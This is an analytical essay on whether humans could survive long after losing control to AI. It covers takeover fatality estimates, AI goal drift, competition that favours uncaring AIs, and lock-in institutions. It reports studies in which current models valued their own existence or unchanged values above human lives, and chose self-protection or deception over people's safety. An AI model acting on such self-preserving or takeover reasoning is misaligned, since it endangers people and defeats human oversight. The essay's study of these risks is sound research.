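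Whether AIs would rob people also depends on how much they would lose and gain by it. Salib and Goldstein mention that people might set up a system that would destroy resources AI wanted if it ever took over. AI would then lose more by attacking, but people able to maintain such a threat would not be powerless. People without one would be safest if they owned very little, because taking it would hardly be worth even a small disruption. But a small holding might become more valuable later. A few million square kilometres of farmland would tempt machines much more if they had run out of other land.

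Finally, law protects the weak better when their claims are hard to separate from everyone else's. AI systems and humans could hold shares in the same companies and funds, and an attack on a fund would then hurt both. That would make it harder to rob only the humans, but still possible if a register showed who owned each share. In 2022 Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves, and humans would be at least as easy to distinguish from AI systems as Russia was from Brazil. Other central banks bought more gold after the freeze, some of them probably to avoid the same treatment, but they kept holding dollars.

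AI systems might be able to take people's property without breaking the law. They could raise taxes on land, force owners to sell it, or let inflation erode people's incomes, as happened to the samurai. Duvenaud expects that an AI-run society might see human lifestyles as "criminally decadent". In his example, a few people occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds, which the rest of society considers more deserving. Taking that acre would look like a reform, and AIs that used their own land efficiently need not fear the same treatment.

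Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument against humans collecting a small income forever. AI systems might keep paying it because changing an old rule wasn't worth the trouble, much as Britain still pays its king. This arrangement could last a long time if it cost them little and many of them relied on the same courts as humans. It would be least reliable when land or energy became scarce, because people would then most need their property and AI systems would gain most by taking it.

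## Would slight concern for humans be enough to keep them alive?

Even if the law stopped protecting people, they might survive because whoever held power cared about them a little. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a tiny amount of concern could be enough, because keeping people alive would take almost none of a very powerful AI's resources. He considers only AI takeover. He calls the topic very speculative and his notes low-effort, but he gives a number for most steps of his argument, so it is easy to see where others disagree.

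### What would it cost to spare people?

Greenblatt agrees that AI systems with no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone. He thinks this would probably happen through rapid industrial expansion, in which machines might boil the oceans with waste heat or take living things apart for fuel. An AI that wanted to prevent these deaths could build shelters, move people into them and then continue expanding. He thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth habitable and growing mostly in space would delay it longer, but probably still by less than a year.

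An AI able to travel between galaxies would lose so little from this delay because it would have far more to gain elsewhere than on Earth. Probes travelling at close to the speed of light could reach roughly 20 billion galaxies, and the expansion of the universe puts about four of those out of reach each year. A year's delay would therefore lose the AI about one part in five billion of everything it could ever use, which fits Greenblatt's estimate of less than a billionth. Letting humans keep a whole star afterwards would mean giving up less than one part in 10^20, so nearly all the loss comes from the delay at the start.

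Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A trillionth of humanity's annual output is about $100. Christiano points out that societies spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honouring gods that most of their members don't believe in. A billionth is still only about $110,000, roughly the cost of employing one or two people in a rich country.

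Slight concern might keep people alive without giving them a good life. Greenblatt accepts that the AI might destroy the biosphere and keep people in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run the scans on computers, which could take only about a trillionth of its resources. He doesn't count this as death if the person agrees to it or would agree after thinking it over. But if only scans were left, most people would probably call that extinction. His estimates of survival may therefore include outcomes that other people wouldn't count as survival.

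### When sparing people costs more

Greenblatt gives three reasons why slight concern might not be enough. One is that the AI might be impatient, by which he means that it would lose more than a millionth of what it cares about if it were delayed by a month. It wouldn't have to be very impatient by human standards, since valuing each year just 0.0012 per cent less than the year before would be enough. The AI in the earlier example of war, which valued next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, would lose about 0.4 per cent of everything it cared about in a month, which is four million times as much as a billionth. The argument therefore works only if the AI is extremely patient or its concern for people is more than slight. But Greenblatt says impatient AIs would also be less likely to take over, because they would care less about distant rewards and be more willing to accept a deal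 with people.

An AI could also lose more by sparing people if it were racing other AIs. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one stops for a month to build shelters for people, its rival becomes twice as large, and its own share falls from a half to a third, a loss of a sixth of everything. Even a three-day pause would lose it nearly 2 per cent. If both stopped together, neither would lose any of its share, so people would be in danger only if the AIs couldn't agree or couldn't trust each other to keep an agreement.

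Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people would face less danger from competition between AIs, but their survival would depend entirely on what that one AI cared about.

Finally, an AI might care a little about people but never get round to helping them. A company may not want birds to fly into its windows but still never put up the stickers that would prevent it. Greenblatt thinks people and organisations are generally bad at acting on very small priorities. He expects AIs in the middle of a huge industrial project to be better at it, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

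An AI that cared about the Earth in particular would also have to give up much more to keep humans alive. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn the planet into a giant data centre. It could not make up for land occupied by people by going to another galaxy, so the figure of a billionth would be too low.

### Does slight concern mean a small share?

An AI could care slightly about people without being willing to use even a small share of its resources to keep them alive. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 per cent of their fruit money on apples. The commenter argues that an AI might likewise prefer a galaxy to humanity every time it had to choose. A galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars, and an AI might have a use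 for all of them, however many other galaxies it already had.

Another reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that gains 1,000 points for each star it uses and loses 1 point for each human it kills. It would lose 8 billion points by killing everyone, far more than it would gain from using the solar system, so the reader expected it to slow its expansion and let people live. But if a year's delay put four galaxies out of reach, the AI would lose about 400 trillion points, 50,000 times as many as it would lose by killing everyone. It would therefore accept a delay of only about ten minutes to keep people alive.

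Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people however rich it became. Humans often care about others in this way. He thinks that even people who try hard to do the most good overall would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for an extra galaxy. A critic answers that an advanced AI is unlikely to be so insensitive to quantity, because the same habit would make it worse at many other things.

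Slight concern for humans would protect them much better in an AI that follows something like a rule against killing than in one that weighs everything against everything else. It is hard to know which kind of AI training would produce. An AI might learn such a rule, since people have written a great deal about rules of this kind and developers train AI to follow some of them. Training it to get the best result on difficult tasks might instead teach it to make trade-offs among everything.

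### Would the AI want actual people?

Soares's main objection is that keeping real humans alive is a very specific thing to want. He argues that making an AI care about people even slightly would be almost as hard as aligning it completely, if that concern had to survive as the AI became more capable and thought its values through. He made this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, two years before Greenblatt's notes, so it is not a direct reply to them.

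In the comments, he says he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but that it might use the same resources to make a version it liked better. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up changing it, for example to stop wild animals suffering. He doesn't count an improved copy of humanity as survival.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contained energy, and people now satisfy it with sweeteners that contain almost none. Training might similarly give an AI tastes that it satisfies by treating people well while it is weak, but could satisfy better in other ways once it is powerful. For instance, an AI that enjoyed approval might prefer simple programs that praised it constantly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect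 that few of the strange goals an AI might have would be best served by healthy, free humans. They don't expect people to survive as pets either, because an AI that wanted pets could probably design ones it preferred.

Humans have treated other humans in this way while believing they were helping. From the 1880s, the Canadian government took Indigenous children from their families and put them in church-run boarding schools meant to turn them into Christian, English-speaking Canadians. Thousands of the children died. Many of the people responsible cared about what they thought the children should become, but very little about what the children or their parents wanted.

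Greenblatt thinks the kind of concern that matters is respect for the wishes of people who already exist. An AI with this respect would not replace people with something it considered better, because they would object. He suggests that people would show the same respect to aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet. His critics say that he is generalising from one species, and that if an AI had this attitude, researchers would already have solved most of the alignment problem. One commenter replies that developers are trying to build systems that resemble human minds, not picking minds at random, so the systems may well share some human attitudes.

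That reply makes Soares's target look less narrow. Companies have commercial reasons to train AI to find out what people want and do it, so training is more likely to produce some respect for people's wishes than something like a love of human bodies. But an AI that had taken over would already have ignored what people wanted on the most important question they could face, which makes it less likely to respect their other wishes. This objection applies less to gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their influence to AI systems that had always done as they were told.

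### Could someone reward the AI for sparing people?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it expected someone else to reward it. In the simplest case, it might one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or for evidence that it had treated humans well. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation run by somebody who wanted to see how it behaved and would reward it for being kind.

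One proposal, acausal trade, is a bargain between parties who never communicate. Suppose another civilisation had kept control of its AI and had some sympathy for humans who had lost control of theirs. It could predict what our AI wanted, and use some of its resources to bring that about if it concluded that our AI would spare people. Our AI, reasoning about such civilisations, might spare people because it expected them to predict that choice and use their resources this way. For this to work, both sides would have to predict each other well, and our AI would have to care about what happens in places it could never observe.

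About 60 per cent of Greenblatt's hope that an AI would have some reason to keep people alive comes from rewards of this kind, and 40 per cent from the AI's own concern for humans. Soares has said that one version of the idea looks like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examines it closely. He does find it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but that is not usually what people hope for when they ask whether AI would kill them.

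Others doubt that the buyers would want people to keep living as they do now. Some aliens might prefer frozen humans, edited ones or a zoo. An AI that didn't yet know its customers would have good reason to store scans of everyone, which it could sell to the widest range of buyers or use to recreate people later. There may also be very few civilisations that both kept control of their AI and want to spend anything on humans elsewhere. Greenblatt answers that if many civilisations exist, only a small fraction of them need to care. He also thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for people as death. Nobody has evidence about what aliens want, though, so any estimate here is close to a pure guess.

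### Putting numbers on it

In his original notes, Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AI took over, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of extinction, which he defines as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He also expected about half of the people alive at the time to die. This is an average over outcomes, some in which everyone dies and others in which hardly anyone does. These figures are his personal judgments and aren't based on measurements.

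| Cause | Chance that many or most people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| **All causes** | About 50% of people die on average | About 25% |

In estimating the risk from industrial expansion, Greenblatt started with an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. He gave a 20 per cent chance that this would not be enough, because of impatience, a race or neglect. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 per cent chance that slight motives would exist and save most people. He raised this to about 75 per cent because some AIs might care a lot about people, and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that a large fraction of people die, which includes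 the 15 per cent chance he guessed for everyone dying.

The smaller figures cover killing by AIs that actively want people dead, perhaps because training gave them a strange preference about humans, and deaths during the takeover, such as when an AI kills people to remove a threat. Greenblatt expects fewer deaths during the takeover than many of his critics do, partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of the population. One critic replied that coup leaders want a living population to rule, whereas an AI might not.

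The three extinction figures add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds another 26 points and brings the total to about 50 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent estimate. In later comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35 per cent. If we accept that figure and give no weight to outside rewards, the chance that slight concern would save people falls to 0.35 × 0.8 = 28 per cent. The reader who imagined the AI with a points system put the chance of any reason to spare people, including rewards, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would make the chance of being saved this way at most 8 to 12 per cent.

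Greenblatt also became less optimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent. If the 25 per cent figure covers only industrial expansion and his other guesses stayed the same, his total for extinction would be about 34 per cent.

Greenblatt has also revised his guesses downward. In a comment under Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later cut it to about 20 per cent. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent.

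### Would an AI kill only some people?

Levin, a critic who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He gives a 63 per cent chance that it would kill less than 1 per cent of people, and an 8 per cent chance that it would kill between 1 and 99 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent covers extinction and cases where a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these don't assume that a takeover has happened. If a takeover did happen, Levin would expect about 89 per cent of people to die.

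Levin expects extreme outcomes for several reasons. People would fight rather than let the oceans boil, and would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to kill them all. An AI would spare people during the takeover but let billions die afterwards only if it cared about them by just the right amount. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can rise suddenly. He compares the range of outcomes to that of plane accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill only some of the passengers.

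The plane comparison is misleading in one way, because the passengers all hit the ground together. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and past disasters have often killed much of a population without killing all of it. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, and most of the conquered peoples described earlier lost between half and nine tenths of their number. Levin could reply that germs and settlers didn't have the power to kill everyone, whereas an AI might have far more than it needed. That is a reasonable answer for an AI that wants people dead, but one that simply neglected them could still cause something more like a famine, which kills the poorest people first.

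Levin's 89 per cent also seems to depend on how he counts takeovers. If about half of humanity dies in his intermediate cases, his figures imply expected deaths of 33 per cent (29 + 4) overall. Dividing 33 by the 37 per cent of cases in which at least 1 per cent of people die gives 89 per cent. This assumes that every takeover kills at least 1 per cent of people, but Greenblatt considers it possible that a takeover would spare nearly everyone. If takeovers of that kind made up 10 points of the other 63 per cent of cases, expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 70 per cent.

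Levin's argument is stronger when he questions whether the AI would weigh its options at all. He observes that when current systems defy people, they often seem confused or appear to be playing a malicious character. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. Sparing people would take only a billionth of its resources, but that is little reassurance if the AI never considers it.

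### How do current AI models value human lives?

Researchers can at least ask existing AI models to choose between outcomes involving human lives. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to make thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives or receiving a sum of money. They then gave each outcome a score *μ* and a measure of uncertainty *σ*, so that the chance of a model choosing A over B was

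P(A over B) = Φ((*μ*A − *μ*B) ÷ √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²))

Here Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. The scores can also give exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value a Nigerian life about 20 times as highly as an American one. The pseudonymous writer Arctotherium followed up on this result by testing newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. Mazeika and colleagues also found models that seemed to value their own existence above human well-being.

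Those exchange rates depend on what the model is doing at the time. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for the typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across these settings was 2.47 times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

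A twofold or threefold difference would not matter much to Greenblatt's argument, which only requires an AI to be willing to give up a billionth. It matters much more whether these answers reflect anything that would guide an AI's actions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by telling seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Many of the outcomes were lives saved in a particular country or among followers of a particular religion.

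The models stated very consistent preferences, but they did no better work for outcomes they ranked high than for ones they ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 77 per cent, so they were able to do better. They did somewhat worse work when success would fund something harmful, which suggests that training had given them some aversion to causing harm, even though their stated preferences between lives didn't motivate them.

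Tests in which a model has to act give mixed results. In *ConflictBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) placed models in 150 simulated conflicts between human interests and the AI's own goals or survival. In one scenario, an AI can prevent an explosion that would kill workers only by destroying itself. GPT-5 consistently put people first in 84 per cent of the cases that set human safety directly against its own survival. In cases where a model could protect itself by deceiving people, the figure fell to 62 per cent for GPT-5 and was 12 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some models that had chosen to protect people reversed that choice as the pressure increased. Another AI model scored the tests, partly by reading the models' stated reasoning, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

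These studies mostly used models that are no longer the strongest. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it measures which prominent people, companies and countries they favour, not how they weigh numbers of lives. A system able to take over the world would also have been trained differently and, unlike the models in these tests, would know that nobody could correct it afterwards.

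## Could humans survive for centuries without control?

People who lost power might survive the first few decades because the AI systems in charge cared about them slightly or had no reason to harm them. Because extinction is permanent, surviving for centuries would mean getting through every later war, shortage and change of mind among those systems, with little ability to prevent any of them.

### How do small risks add up?

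If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that humans are still alive halves about every 693 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.001). It falls to about 14 per cent after 2,000 years and one in 22,000 after 10,000. Greenblatt's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover also works out to about 0.1 per cent a year, if the risk is the same every year.

A smaller constant hazard also ends in extinction, but much later. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an estimate of about a one in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will kill everyone or permanently end civilisation this century. That is roughly one in a million a year, and at that rate the chance of survival would take almost 700,000 years to fall to 50%. Whether humans would last five centuries therefore depends much more on the size of the hazard than on the fact that extinction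 is permanent.

Humans could also last for ever if the hazard fell fast enough. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 50 years. The total hazard over all time is then 0.01 × 50 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance of never dying out is e^(−0.72), or about 49 per cent. The chance of extinction is about 30 per cent in the first 50 years and only 21 per cent in all the time after that.

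The general rule is

chance of surviving for ever = e^(−*H*), where *H* = ∫ *h*(*t*) d*t* from now onwards

Here *h*(*t*) is the hazard at time *t*, and *H* is the total hazard over all time. People have some chance of lasting forever if *H* is finite, and none if it is infinite. *H* can be infinite even if the hazard keeps falling. For example, a hazard of 1 ÷ (100 + *t*) starts at 1 per cent a year and falls to 0.1 per cent a year after 900 years, but the chance of surviving those 900 years is only 10 per cent. The chance of surviving 9,900 years is 1 per cent.

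Nobody knows how dangerous life under AI would be, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average estimate of the risk suggests. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in 100,000. Humans would then have about a 52 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, because they would almost certainly survive if the risk were the lower one. If they instead faced the average of the two risks, about 0.5 per cent a year, their chance would be only 22 per cent. Anyone alive after 300 years could be about 95 per cent sure that the risk had been the lower one. But their survival would be little evidence about a danger that had not yet appeared, such as a later change in the AI's goals.

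### Could people recover first?

Powerless people might reach lasting safety before anything killed them. If their chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year and their chance of reaching lasting safety is 0.01 per cent a year, the share of cases that end in extinction is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent. If both chances were ten times lower, that share would stay the same, but either outcome would take longer to arrive. If the two chances were equal, half the cases would end in lasting safety.

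Even at the first pair of rates, about 72 per cent of populations would still be alive but powerless after 300 years, 26 per cent would have died out, and fewer than 3 per cent would be safe.

People could have lasting safety without regaining power. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will eventually enter one. Extinction is one such state, but a government that reliably protected people for millions of years would be another. So the claim that anything possible eventually happens is no reason to expect extinction in particular. Long-term survival depends on which of these states people are likely to reach first.

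### Does losing power raise the risk?

Humans in control also face risks every year, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, so the argument still needs evidence that losing power would make the total risk higher or harder to reduce.

Humans have used their power to lower some risks. They eradicated smallpox, and in 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If they lost that power, they might notice a similar danger but could only ask somebody else to deal with it.

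AI might also reduce risks that people have handled badly. A system that controlled every army could prevent a nuclear war, and it could probably detect a new disease sooner than any health ministry. But its own choices could create a new hazard. People would be in danger over the long run if that hazard stayed high, and there are several reasons to think it might.

### Would AI systems keep the same goals?

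Barnett, who thinks AI systems would have good reasons to respect human property, has also described how people could lose their protection without any deception or revolt at the start. In his scenario, AI and robots go from producing about a tenth of the world's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire and leave decisions to AI, though they keep their official titles. At first, almost all the AI systems are content to work for people, though their goals differ slightly from people's. Those goals then drift, partly because of competition and partly because the systems develop their own culture, until the systems decide it is better to stop listening to humans.

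Barnett thinks this could take years or decades rather than centuries, because AI would speed up every other kind of change. He considers it somewhat likely but puts the chance below 50 per cent, mainly because people could ask AI to predict the problem and advise them on preventing it.

One commenter asked why the drift would happen at all, since AI systems that truly wanted to do what people wanted would also want their successors to do so, and would check for changes and correct them. A small new motive would be unlikely to last, because the AI's other motives would lead it to correct the change. Barnett replied that humans don't prevent drift in their own values, because stopping it would mean controlling what people say and think, no individual can do much about it, each step looks harmless, and some people welcome it as moral progress. The commenter answered that most of these obstacles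 would be smaller for AI, because developers can design, test and monitor it in ways they could never apply to people.

The commenter's case is strongest for an AI that defers to people's wishes. An AI that merely had similar goals of its own might not see a slight change in those goals as a fault. Both sides accept that competition could weaken the safeguards. A rich AI society could easily afford to monitor its members' goals if everyone did it, but each owner might cut back on monitoring to keep up with rivals, and would bear only a small part of the harm if AI systems eventually seized power from everyone.

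Changes in AI systems' goals would not always kill people. Barnett's scenario ends in "human disempowerment or extinction", and he would count it as disempowerment if a small minority of AI systems paid to preserve humans like an endangered species. But human survival would depend on goals that could change many times over the centuries. If an AI's concern for humans drifted up and down at random, it would eventually fall too low to keep them alive, and a later rise would come too late. If something kept pulling that concern back towards its starting point, it could take an extremely long time to fall that low.

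### Would competition favour AIs that don't care?

Drift could also have a direction. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition would gradually fill the world with AI systems that have little regard for people. Natural selection works, even without genes, wherever individuals differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet these conditions because companies will use many different systems, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

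Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. In his example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some illegal things, so it will sometimes do better and other companies will copy it. He argues that even if some developers build AI systems that care about people, others will build less caring ones that outcompete them.

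How quickly this would happen depends on how much protecting humans slows an AI system's growth. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of AI systems protect humans, and that doing so slows their growth by 0.1 per cent per generation. The other systems would outnumber them after about 6,900 generations, or 19 years if a generation lasts a day. If protecting humans slowed growth by only a billionth, it would take 6.9 billion generations, or about 19 million years. Hendrycks thinks AI systems might eventually change thousands of times an hour. At a thousand generations an hour, the other systems would become the majority in about 790 years, even if protecting humans slowed growth by only a billionth.

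A one-time cost, such as building shelters, would set AI systems back slightly but would not compound in this way. Leaving people land whose rent kept rising would be a recurring cost, and selection could work against it for as long as competition lasted.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development looks more like the breeding of farm animals than like evolution in the wild. Engineers have some idea what a change will do before they make it. They can redesign a system from scratch or borrow features from a competitor, whereas wild species mostly change through small, unplanned variations. Breeders can also select for obedience and gentleness, so fierce competition between AI companies need not produce ruthless AI. Boudry still takes evolution seriously as a source of selfishness. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he considers it better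 established than the more common argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal.

The comparison with farm animals is reassuring only while humans do the breeding. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision, as we would expect them to once humans had lost control. AI systems might then do the breeding themselves. They could use as much foresight as human breeders and would have reason to weed out designs that threatened them, but they would select for their own purposes.

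Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, disagree with him about how close AI is to this kind of evolution, and argue that uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions. Their original paper, summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines this. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, central control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would need a way to measure when a system's ability to evolve is great enough to require such control. These measures are ways to avoid losing power, so people who had already lost it could not use them.

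Hendrycks thinks global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop selection, because selection needs competition. He also argues that this would be good for AI systems, which might otherwise waste their resources on endless arms races. The systems would therefore have their own reason to end the competition. That would remove one threat to people, although the systems could agree on a peace that excluded people.

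The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI systems to keep each other in check indefinitely, and thinks this is more likely than a worldwide alliance against humans. Mowshowitz replies that monkeys survive because many people want them to and have the resources to protect them, not because of checks and balances among humans. If AI systems were competing hard, he argues, none of them would control where the competition led, so none could stop it from using up what people need. Checks and balances might prevent a single AI from killing everyone, but they offer little protection against a loss that no AI had planned.

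### Would people stop having children?

A population can die out without a disaster if people have too few children. Women need to have about 2.1 children each on average to keep the population steady. The world average is about 2.2 and falling, and South Korea's was about 0.75 in 2024.

If the world average settled at 1.5 children per woman and generations were 30 years apart, eight billion people would shrink to about 280 million in 300 years and to a thousand in about 1,400 years. At South Korea's fertility rate, the population would fall to a thousand in about 460 years.

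These figures assume that everyone behaves alike. Some groups, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, have large families and keep most of their children in the community. If 1 per cent of people averaged three children per woman and their descendants did the same, the group would grow from 80 million to about 2.8 billion in 300 years. Low birth rates would probably change which groups made up humanity long before they caused extinction.

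Losing power could raise or lower birth rates. AI companions might replace human partners, and people might not want to bring children into a world where they would have no say. But free housing and childcare could make large families easier. Medicine that slowed or ended ageing would make a low birth rate matter much less, because fewer people would die each year.

A high birth rate could also be risky for people who depend on others. A population that grew by 2 per cent a year would double every 35 years, as would its need for food and land. Whoever supported it might then decide to limit births, as the American government does with wild horses. Falling fertility is therefore most dangerous if somebody else controls it, or if it leaves a population so small that a single accident could wipe it out.

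### Could AI make a safe arrangement last?

AI might also be able to protect people for far longer than any government has lasted. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible for institutions to pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They do not claim that this is likely.

An institution of this kind would first need to keep an exact record of its goals. It could store digital copies in many places and use computers to compare them and correct errors. If it had ten sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, and replaced any losses before the next year, the chance of losing all ten in any given year would be one in 10^20. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would be a serious threat.

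The copies could contain whole minds as well as written rules. Judges have to guess what an old constitution's drafters would have thought about a new problem, but an AI institution could restart the original AI and ask it. The institution could also give several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their answers, to guard against a misleading account of the facts.

AI systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to a version that has passed thorough tests, and having less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned the most. A very cautious institution could halt progress in philosophy or technology to avoid ideas that might change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out every source of drift in goals, but they think it more likely than not that an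 institution could remove any it wanted to.

The institution would also have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Governments have fallen because of foreign invasions, revolts, new technology and the deaths of their leaders. A world government run by AI would face no foreign armies, and its soldiers would not mutiny. It could watch every human if necessary. The authors think the main exception would be a powerful alien civilisation, which it probably wouldn't encounter for billions of years.

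It is less clear how much difference immortal leaders would make. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that death has always limited how long one set of values could dominate, and that AI or advanced medicine could remove this limit. But Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than ageing, so a ruler who wanted to last for centuries would have to deal with those as well.

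An institution would not need to be this secure from the start. Forethought describes rulers who can probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether they succeed depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stretch to the next. If each stretch had a 10 per cent chance of failure, the rulers would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten million, but they would eventually fall. If the chance of failure started at 10 per cent and halved with each stretch, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

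An institution could survive for centuries without keeping any people alive. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI civilisation could use nuclear power if dust from a volcano blocked out the sun for several years, and that biological diseases would not affect it. Humans would still need food and medicine. The institution would make them safer only if protecting them was one of its goals and it prepared for disasters that threatened humans more than the institution itself.

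### Who would set the goals?

The case for lock-in depends on somebody having both the power to create such an institution and AI that reliably does what they intend. Finnveden and colleagues have in mind a group with uncontested economic and military dominance, or an agreement among most of the world's powers. Lock-in would preserve that group's goals, whether or not they were good for everyone else. People who wanted lock-in to protect them would have to set it up before they lost their influence.

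Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, when the AI would set the goals. The AI could presumably use many of the same methods to preserve its own goals, but that would help people only if it already wanted them alive.

Gradual disempowerment might give people longer to act, but they might never stop to decide what to preserve. Governments could agree early on that AI systems would enforce a few basic protections. Forethought suggests that rival countries might sign treaties of this kind if each could inspect the other's AI and check that it would obey. This could solve the commitment problem that makes ordinary promises to a weaker side unreliable. Humans would have to write the protections carefully, because a rule that prohibited only human extinction could permit a reserve of a thousand people.

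Forethought also describes a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that even weak groups can keep the territory they start with. That could protect people for a very long time if they started with enough of it. But they would have to control the defences, so they would not be completely powerless.

Lock-in would make extinction less likely, but it would also make people less likely to regain control. The surveillance that prevented a hostile AI from replacing the institution would also prevent people from doing so. Few might object if the rules treated people well, but if the rules were cruel or contained a serious mistake, people could be stuck with them for as long as humans survived. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. In that case, people would have kept an important kind of power.

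### Four ways to live without power

Between control and extinction there are several ways people might live, and they could fail for different reasons.

| How people live | What sustains it | What would end it | Does it recover from a shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wealthy owners | Income from land and shares, under laws that AI systems also rely on | Confiscation, heavy taxes or AI systems abandoning those laws | After a financial crash, probably. After confiscation, no, because owners could not force anyone to return their property |
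| On a protected reserve | Some AI systems' lasting wish to keep humans, and a low cost of doing so | Loss of interest, a better use for the land, or pollution from outside | Numbers can grow back if the reserve stays intact, but people cannot recover lost land |
| As dependants | Regular supplies of food, housing and medicine from AI or a government | A cut in supplies, a breakdown or strict limits on births | Only if the supplier acts quickly, since people may have lost the skills and tools to feed themselves |
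| Under a small human group with AI | The rulers' control of the AI, and their ties to other people | The AI escaping their control, a fight over succession, or a decision to get rid of everyone else | The rulers may recover. Others recover only if the rulers let them |

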